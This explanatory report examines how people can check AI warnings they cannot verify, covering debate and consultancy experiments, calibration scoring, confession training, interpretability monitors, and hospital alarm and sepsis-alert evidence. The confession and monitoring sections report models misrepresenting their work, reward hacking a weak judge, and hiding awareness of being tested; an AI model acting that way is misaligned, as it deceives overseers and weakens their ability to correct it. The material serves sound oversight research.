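In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who questioned a chatbot answered hard multiple-choice questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. This seemed to show that people can get more correct answers with an AI's help than the AI gets by itself, and Fok and Weld count part of the experiment among their five successes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts to see how people had done this.

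On factual questions, longer questioning was associated with worse results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the others. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they would score 79% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), even though the person never catches an error on the questions they can't answer themselves. If the chatbot knew everything the person knows, the pair would do no better than the chatbot alone.

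The message counts don't prove this, since people may also write more when a question is hard. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gains. They found no such pattern in Bowman's other task, which used questions about long stories that participants had no time to read. Fok and Weld's table uses that task, so this concern doesn't apply to their example.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

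*Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, describes the first experiment, in which 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. Average accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the model's own 75%. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both sides did help when the model was wrong, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned.

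Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong beforehand, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. So people can sometimes expose an AI's error on a subject they don't know, but only about one in five did so here, even with instructions on how to cross-examine the model.

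The main experiment gave people more time and let them use other sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers based in Britain worked through 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, knowing that these were usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also got six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. The guided group scored 73% and the unguided group 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer.

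The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Many participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding nothing is strong evidence only if the search would probably have exposed a wrong answer. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right and 20 minutes of research would expose four in five wrong answers, finding nothing raises that chance to 94%. If the research would expose only one in five, the chance rises to just 79%. GPT-4's guidance didn't make the search much more revealing. For the 12 questions it had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

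Participants showed some judgement, moving less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple methods, lay evaluators and questions with two possible answers, and they did not test debates with several rounds. But a bank that receives a warning about its encryption is in much the same position as these freelancers. If its staff spend an afternoon on the claim and find nothing wrong with it, they may end up more confident than their search justifies.

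### Debates before human judges

Debate is meant to supply the contradiction that the freelancers couldn't find. Since the first tests, which Carro and colleagues review, it has been unclear whether it does so for human judges. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about stories they couldn't read in full. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges of debates became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In consultancy, as Recchia and colleagues note, judges became less accurate with stronger advisers because they agreed with them more often, whether the advisers were right or wrong.

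Later experimenters chose subjects on which judges already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who watched debates about COVID-19 claims judged 70.1% of the claims correctly. AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five versions of an experiment on little-known technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half began with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of at most 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, while in the consultancy group it went from 51% to 49%.

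The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so random guessing after the debate would have raised its score by nine points. The two groups' final scores also differ by nine points, but with roughly 100 people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

Accuracy rose more, from 46% to 65%, when Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of several people and gave confident ones more weight. Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. AI judges were less dependable, since debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's. Discussion could also do harm if all the judges were copies of one model. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one only 9% of the time. In panels of different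 models with varied personas, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time.

How good these results are depends on the comparison. In consultancy, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%, which makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. Recchia and colleagues instead had the AI give its own answer, and a judge who always agreed would have scored 75%. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method beat always agreeing with the AI's own answer.

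Defenders of debate can fairly reply that an adviser that is right 75% of the time is doing its best to help, while oversight exists for AIs that may not be. If an AI is not trying to help, always agreeing with it would be the worst policy, however well that policy scored before. Debate is also primarily a way of training AIs, and the 2026 result from Kenton and colleagues suggests that a modest advantage for the truth can add up over thousands of judgments. But someone who has to act on a single warning gets only one verdict, and one from a judge who is right 58% of the time is a weak basis for replacing a bank's encryption.

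A debate may also affect how people answer other questions on the same topic. In a study by Carro and colleagues, 51% of people answered the original question correctly before the debate, and 58% answered a different question on the same topic correctly after it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Such a carry-over would be welcome if the debate had informed people fairly, but less so after an accurate but slanted debate of the kind Holland and colleagues describe.

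### Experts as the only standard

Some claims cannot be checked against a known correct answer, such as the claim that one line of safety research matters more than another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models predict experts' choices between safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them.

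At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments that researchers had discussed in pairs and felt strongly confident about. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and they estimate human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%.

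The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Most of the other models were indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In the full paper, Baig and colleagues attribute part of the problem to models favouring whichever proposal answered the question more closely, although the instructions said not to focus on that. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

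The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong thought that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to form a considered opinion. Even so, the low initial agreement matters when someone asks an expert to check an AI's warning. If the warning depends on judgments like these, one expert's quick rejection is weak evidence that it is wrong.

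### Known answers and simulated ignorance

Baig and colleagues used agreement among experts as a substitute for a known correct answer. In most of the other experiments, the researchers knew the correct answer and chose or arranged conditions in which participants could not easily find it. Researchers call one form of this design "sandwiching" because the AI is more capable than the participants but less capable than the experts who supply the answers.

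| Experiment | Why participants could not easily check | How the experimenters knew the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, stories | They had five minutes for a long story | The story contained it |
| Michael and colleagues | They could not see the text | The text contained it |
| McAleese and colleagues | The bugs were subtle | Contractors had planted them |
| Recchia and colleagues | They lacked specialist knowledge | Specialists had verified it |
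| Carro and colleagues | They were not experts on the topic | The researchers had written true and false statements |

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) is an exception because its debates were about subjective questions. Without right answers, an experiment can measure whether a debater persuades the judge but not whether the judge ends up closer to the truth.

A text hidden from the judge is a poor substitute for a danger that nobody understands yet. The text settles the question and both debaters can read it, so the honest debater always has the evidence to expose a lie. With a new danger, the decisive evidence may not exist, and the second AI may share the first one's mistake. Carro and colleagues cite two results that suggest how much this difference matters. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges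 answer directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who receives an unverifiable warning cannot directly check whether the debaters meet that condition.

Once an AI knows more than every expert, nobody can supply the correct answers for an experiment, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller gaps in ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises a study in which Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how often a weaker overseer succeeded against a stronger AI in four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but in all four games the overseer succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

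## Tests of whether an AI's confidence matches its accuracy

People who cannot judge an AI's reasons can still check its record. If the AI attached a probability to each earlier claim, and people later learned which claims were true, they can calculate how often its "90%" claims were right. This record covers only the claims that somebody managed to check. The test matters because, as Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found, people keep paying attention to stated probabilities even from a source that has often exaggerated.

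### Scoring ten warnings

A reliability table tests an AI's calibration, or how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Investigators find out which of the AI's warnings were true, group the warnings by stated confidence, and compare the confidence in each group with the share that were true.

| Stated confidence | Warnings | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 15 points |
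| 60% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 40 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of warnings in each group, which here is 27.5 points. Ten warnings are too few to prove much, because even if the AI's 95% confidence were accurate, a group of five would contain at least one false warning 23% of the time.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each warning's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 if the warning was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and the score can be calculated without grouping warnings. At a stated probability of 95%, the squared difference is 0.0025 for a true warning and 0.9025 for a false one. The ten warnings have a Brier score of 0.25.

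If five of an AI's ten warnings are true, rating all ten at 50% would make it perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which to investigate first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that any model can reach a calibration error of zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, as *CALIBER* (2026) does. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half.

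| Ratings for the same ten warnings | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for five, 20% for five | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 50% for all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 95% for five, 60% for five | 27.5 points | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The last two sets of ratings have the same Brier score but different faults. With enough past cases, a receiver can correct the overconfident AI by reading its 95% as 80% and its 60% as 20%, but no number of past cases can correct the AI that always states 50%, because its ratings do not distinguish one warning from another.

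*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes a hospital alert system with a correctable fault. The system learned from the records of heart-surgery patients which drugs and tests doctors usually order for a patient in a given condition, and it raised an alert when a decision was unusual. Its score measured how unusual the decision was, not the probability that the alert was useful. Fifteen physicians reviewed 222 alerts, three to each alert, and an alert counted as true if at least two of the three found it useful. In the lowest band of scores, 25% of the alerts were true, compared with 66% in the highest band. A hospital could show staff those percentages, much like the graded alarms in the laboratory experiments.

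The scores separated useful alerts from useless ones only weakly (AUROC 0.64). The physicians' judgments were also an uncertain standard, since two reviewers of the same alerts agreed only 59% to 80% of the time. One false alert recommended the blood thinner heparin for a patient who was going back to surgery because of bleeding. Only the doctors' written notes mentioned the bleeding, and the system did not read them, so its score could not take the bleeding into account.

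### Obtaining a language model's confidence

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability it gave its answer is one measure of its confidence. But *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often keep these probabilities private and that training on human ratings can distort them.

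Users can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. When they ask matters, because a model that has finished its reasoning can take that reasoning into account. *Blind Spots* (2026), a test of AI agents on computer tasks, asked beforehand. It showed each model only the task instructions, asked five times for its chance of success and averaged the estimates.

In *ConfidenceBench*, 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated a probability for each answer. Each question had four options, so guessing at random and always stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning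 effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then slipped to 0.121 at high effort.

Beating random guessing is easy for a model that usually knows the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have earned a Brier score of 0.143 (lower is better) by stating 82.7% every time. Its actual score was 28% better than that. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by the same method, but their actual score was about half that. A reader would therefore have gained more from the volunteer's individual percentages than from the model's, although the two actual Brier scores are almost equal.

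A third method is to ask the same question more than once and see whether the answers agree. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it declined to answer. The table shows the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong, calculated from the published scores.

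| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after agreement check | Wrong, after agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Like a higher alert threshold, the check removes many false claims and some true ones. Among the answers GPT-5 gave, it raised the share that were right from 53% to 75%. The other quarter were wrong but still passed, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

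### Rewarding honest confidence

Models may be overconfident because developers reward them for guessing. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that under this scoring, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper graded answers this way. Developers who choose models by their scores will tend to choose ones that guess. A security test that gives a point for each real flaw reported and deducts nothing for false reports would likewise favour an AI that reports everything.

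"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a penalty for mistakes in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero. At t = 90%, a mistake loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it should decline. The same reasoning applies to alerts, where a system should need more confidence to issue a warning when false alarms do more harm relative to missed events.

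In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave the four models instructions of this kind. The models declined more questions as the stakes rose, but not enough. When an answer was worth giving only if it was more than 75% likely to be right, all four scored below zero, which means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. They also scored below zero when the threshold was 90%, so in both cases each model would have scored higher by declining every question.

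Developers can also reward honest confidence during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give both an answer and a confidence q, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong

A model that states 80% confidence earns 0.96 if its answer is right and loses 0.64 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating p as its confidence, which earns an average reward of p². The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and rating it honestly. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports that Damani and colleagues proved this for a particular class of proper scoring rules. Proper scoring rules reward honest reports and are also used in peer prediction.

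Some other proper rules would encourage wrong answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. A model whose best answer is 30% likely to be right would expect a reward of −0.31 for giving that answer and stating 30%, but it could get zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%.

### Models that report their own misconduct

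The Brier reward requires someone to know the right answers during training. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that doesn't. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, it receives a further instruction to write a confession that lists everything the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether the answer did each thing, and mentions any doubts. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. The OpenAI researchers whom Willison (2026) quotes compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep its original reward.

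In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled an 11-word sentence "(12)" but reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is of all cases, including those where it behaved well. The model therefore left about 9% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI gives no comparable average for false confessions, in which the model admits to something it did not do. False confessions could be the larger problem in ordinary use. Misbehaviour is presumably much rarer there, so even a low rate of false confessions could make most confessions false.

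OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge that the model could fool. The model's answers got worse while the judge's ratings of them rose, a problem known as reward hacking. Its confessions became more accurate, although the same judge scored them. OpenAI thinks the confessions improved because a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent lie.

A critic on LessWrong, in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, thinks honesty may be the easiest course for a model today but doubts that this will last. A judge can check a confession by looking for the fault the model described, but checking a report that everything is fine is as hard as checking the original answer.

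OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. So even an honest confession would not correct a false warning if the AI had not detected that it was false.

### From checkable to uncheckable claims

All these tests require someone to know the answer or be able to establish what the model did. A reliability table includes only warnings that someone can check, so it can look perfect even if the AI is badly overconfident about the rest.

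Conformal prediction is a statistical method whose guarantee about error rates holds however good or bad the model is. Suppose a monitor has given suspicion scores to 99 cases known to be harmless, and raises an alert only if a new case scores higher than all of them. If the new case is also harmless and comes from the same source, it is no more likely than any of the others to have the highest of the 100 scores, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. More commonly, the method produces a set of possible answers instead of an alert. The user chooses a level such as 90%, and the method uses past errors to make the set large enough to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

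The guarantee applies only to the average over all cases, so a system could reach 90% overall by being right 95% of the time on eight-ninths of its cases and 50% of the time on the rest. The old and new cases must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. Uncheckable warnings are likely to break this assumption. The past cases are the ones whose truth somebody could establish, and whatever makes a new case impossible to check, such as its novelty, may also make the AI more likely to be wrong. Statisticians can correct for a known change in the mix of cases, but not for a kind of case missing from the record.

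Researchers can imitate the problem by calibrating a model on easy questions and then testing it on hard ones whose answers they know. *ConfidenceBench* did not do this, but its results for four kinds of question give little reason to assume that calibration carries over. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. It was slightly underconfident on questions whose answers it could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Lowering all its confidence ratings to correct for the puzzles would have made its ratings on the unknowable questions less accurate.

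Better models also tended to state 25% confidence on these unknowable questions, although they guessed right far more often than that. This error is fairly safe, and it shows that models can recognise some of the limits of their knowledge. But the wording of the kiosk question makes it obvious that the model can only guess, while an AI that misreads the evidence for a new danger may have no similar clue that its answer is unreliable.

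The confession tests come closer to testing transfer directly, because OpenAI used kinds of tasks that differed from the training data. The 4.4% figure suggests that honest reporting can carry over to new tasks. But the researchers could still check whether the model had followed its instructions on these tasks.

### Looking inside the model

When researchers cannot check an AI's stated confidence against the truth, they may be able to check it against activity inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), describes one of Anthropic's tools for this. One copy of the model turns a list of internal numbers into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to contain information about the numbers,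 but training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods.

Other tools detect a single kind of behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes detectors that pick up an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking as the model works.

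A similar tool might reveal internal signs of doubt about a warning that an AI has stated with confidence. But if the model internally represents a false warning as true, its internal states could look the same as they would for a true warning. These tools also produce false alarms and misses, which their makers can measure only on cases where they know what the model was doing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

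Anthropic is nevertheless putting more work into such monitors, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

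## Hospital alarms: what the logs and the trials show

Hospitals have unusually good records of alarm fatigue. Their monitors can store each alarm with the patient's heartbeat and blood pressure, so experts can later work out whether the alarm was true. Hospitals also treat thousands of similar patients and usually learn within weeks who survived. Researchers can therefore test a warning that doctors cannot check by showing it for some patients, hiding it for others and comparing death rates.

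### A month of alarms in intensive care

In March 2013, nurses and engineers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) recorded every alarm in the medical centre's five adult intensive care units. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients in 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

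Four nurse scientists then used written rules to judge 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They counted an alarm for a stopped heart as true if the pressure in an artery fell to nearly zero at the same moment, or if the patient's record described a cardiac arrest. They counted it as false if they could see a heartbeat in any of the seven electrical tracings, or leads, that the monitor stored. To test the rules, pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, and they agreed on 95%. They judged 11,251 of all the alarms (89%) to be false and could not decide about 15.

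The share of alarms that were false ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of very slow rhythm. One patient produced 45% of the judged alarms, but that doesn't explain the high overall rate of false alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many false alarms arose because the software did not use all the data it had. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, a heartbeat was visible in at least one lead. The patient with the most alarms had weak signals in the limb leads but an adequate one in the chest lead. Movement, such as brushing teeth, can look like a deadly rhythm in six leads while the seventh stays clean. Pacemakers also caused false alarms, and nurses had switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients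 who needed it.

The nurse scientists could tell whether 94% of the alarms were true or false from the seven leads alone. Nurses on the ward normally saw only two of the seven on the screen, and the lead with a clean signal was often not one of them. They had to print out the event to see the others. A better display would have let them check many of the alarms at the bedside.

Even true alarms seldom called for action. Monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Guidelines advise treating it in hospital only if it causes symptoms and lasts at least 30 seconds. After excluding one patient whose implanted device ended every episode, the researchers found 168 true alarms, 12 of them for episodes that lasted that long. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Roughly one in 300 of the ventricular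 tachycardia alarms signaled such an emergency, but a nurse who ignored them all would have missed six patients in mortal danger.

A patient's death at a US hospital in 2010 drew official attention to alarm fatigue. Monitors sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The alarms were accurate, and anyone could have checked them by walking to the bed, but that isn't enough if people no longer notice the sound. The investigators inferred fatigue from the staff not recalling the alarms, so it is unclear whether the staff had stopped believing them or stopped hearing them.

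The UCSF researchers judged only alarms that went off, so they could not count the dangerous rhythms the monitors missed. They also did not measure how quickly nurses responded. Bonafide and colleagues measured this in 2015 by filming nurses at a children's hospital. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward needed no action, and nurses responded more slowly when they had received more such alarms in the previous two hours. This agrees with the laboratory experiments on false alarms, though either distrust or overload could explain the delay. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that there is still little evidence on how strongly the number of alarms affects alarm fatigue.

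### Turning the alarms down

The simplest remedy is to change the alarm settings that a hospital applies to every patient. The UCSF recordings show what effect some of these changes would have had.

| Change | Alarms in the month before the change | Alarms after it |
|---|---|---|
| Report ventricular tachycardia only after 10 seconds | 168 (true alarms only) | 25 |
| Report a shift in one part of the heart tracing only after a minute | 6,196 | 542 |
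| Silence a slow rhythm that needs no treatment | 381,560 (all audible alarms) | 377,199 |

Each of the first two changes would remove most alarms of the type it targets. A longer delay would remove still more, but the researchers thought that waiting 30 seconds to report ventricular tachycardia would be too extreme, because every episode of that length was a cardiac arrest. UCSF adopted the third change, which eliminates more than 4,000 sounds a month. That is only about 1% of the total and lowers the average from 187 sounds per bed per day to 185, a difference a nurse would be unlikely to notice.

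Boston Medical Center made broader changes to its default alarm limits on one cardiac ward. Whalen and colleagues reported in 2014 that audible alarms there fell by 89%, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000. UCSF had silenced true alarms for the slow rhythm to reduce alarm fatigue. Boston was also trying to reduce alarm fatigue, but it gave that rhythm its highest level of alarm so that nurses would look at it each time. UCSF's researchers objected that the rhythm is harmless and needs no treatment.

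Settings for individual patients can matter more than defaults. One UCSF patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the monitor's upper limit was 130. Over six days, the monitor raised 15,433 alarms about the fast heartbeat and 15,296 about the irregular rhythm, or 211 an hour. If all of these sounded, as the default settings imply, this patient accounted for 8% of the audible alarms in five units. A nurse could have prevented most of them by raising the limit to 150 and silencing the alarm for the known irregular rhythm, but nobody did. The researchers proposed that monitors detect such repetition and prompt staff to consider changing the limit. An AI system that repeatedly reports a known problem could do the same.

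When Cvach and colleagues (2013) had nurses on two hospital units replace the electrodes every day, alarms per bed fell by 46%. At UCSF, though, fresh electrodes would not have prevented most of the false rhythm alarms, because only 9% of them came with a poor signal. Of all the judged alarms, 75% came with a good signal.

In a randomised trial of another remedy, Bonafide and colleagues (2018) had staff on some children's wards use daily safety meetings to discuss the patients with the most alarms, and adjust those patients' monitors. Alarms fell for those patients, but the rate for the wards as a whole hardly changed compared with wards that had no such discussions.

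Fewer alarms do not necessarily mean safer patients. In one analysis that the UCSF researchers cite, waiting 15 seconds instead of five before sounding an alarm would have removed 70% of alarms, but the analysis used old recordings and had no data on how the delay would affect patients. Direct evidence is hard to collect because bad outcomes are uncommon. About 7.6% of the UCSF patients died in hospital. Detecting a one-fifth fall in that rate would require comparing about 8,700 patients, or 19 months of admissions to all five units, and changing alarm settings would probably have a much smaller effect.

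### Software that predicts sepsis

Bedside monitors measure a patient's current condition, while newer software is designed to warn staff before it worsens. This software is most often used to predict sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses.

Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, many without testing it on their own patients. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction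 Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside tests of this version gave AUROC values from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

The model probably performed poorly in part because it used antibiotic orders as evidence. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model's output partly reflected their own suspicion.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. In each system, they set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases it had a chance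 to predict.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Precision | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 48% |

The last column is below 60% because the model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers left out cases of sepsis that began in that hour without a blood count, which were 10% to 30% of cases. The precision figures count each patient once, but in practice the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Without a rule to silence repeats, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

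The second version was better than the first at every site. The first version's precision ranged from 7% to 14%. To catch 60% of cases, the alert threshold had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert only at Michigan. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but not the highest precision, because sepsis was rarest there. A hospital therefore can't tell from another hospital's test what share of its own alerts will be true.

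Whether a sepsis alert counts as true depends partly on how sepsis is defined. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert could raise its own chance of being counted as true by prompting those steps. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after hospitals switched to the new model, which suggests that the effect was small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the second version's scores from doctors during 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, 11% of alerts were true by the definition researchers use most. At the comparable setting, 7% were true by the definition US hospitals use for quality reports.

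Dutta and colleagues also tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. It did not fall when they used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures. The model therefore gives some independent warning, but part of its apparent performance may come from signs that clinicians are already worried.

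### Showing the alert to some doctors and hiding it from others

None of these tests shows whether patients do better when doctors receive the alerts. One study compared death rates among 64,512 patients with kidney injury before and after an alert system was introduced, and found a fall from 10.2% to 9.4%. But other parts of their care may have improved over the same period, so the comparison can't show whether the alerts caused the fall.

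A randomised trial can test whether showing alerts to doctors saves lives. The software assesses every patient, and chance decides whether the doctor sees the result. For the other patients, the computer records any alert without showing it. With enough patients, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody knows about. If clearly fewer patients die in the group with visible alerts, showing the alerts saved lives. Nobody needs to understand the pattern the software found or know which alerts were right. The hidden alerts also let researchers see what happens when nobody acts on a warning, which they can't observe once a doctor has heeded it.

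A trial's result reflects both the alert and the response to it. If deaths don't fall, the software may have been wrong, the doctors may have ignored the alert, or the treatment may not have worked. If deaths do fall, the prediction may account for only part of the drop, because any prompt to look again at a very sick patient might help. To separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the prompt, researchers could add a third group whose alerts come from a simple rule, such as a heart rate above a set limit.

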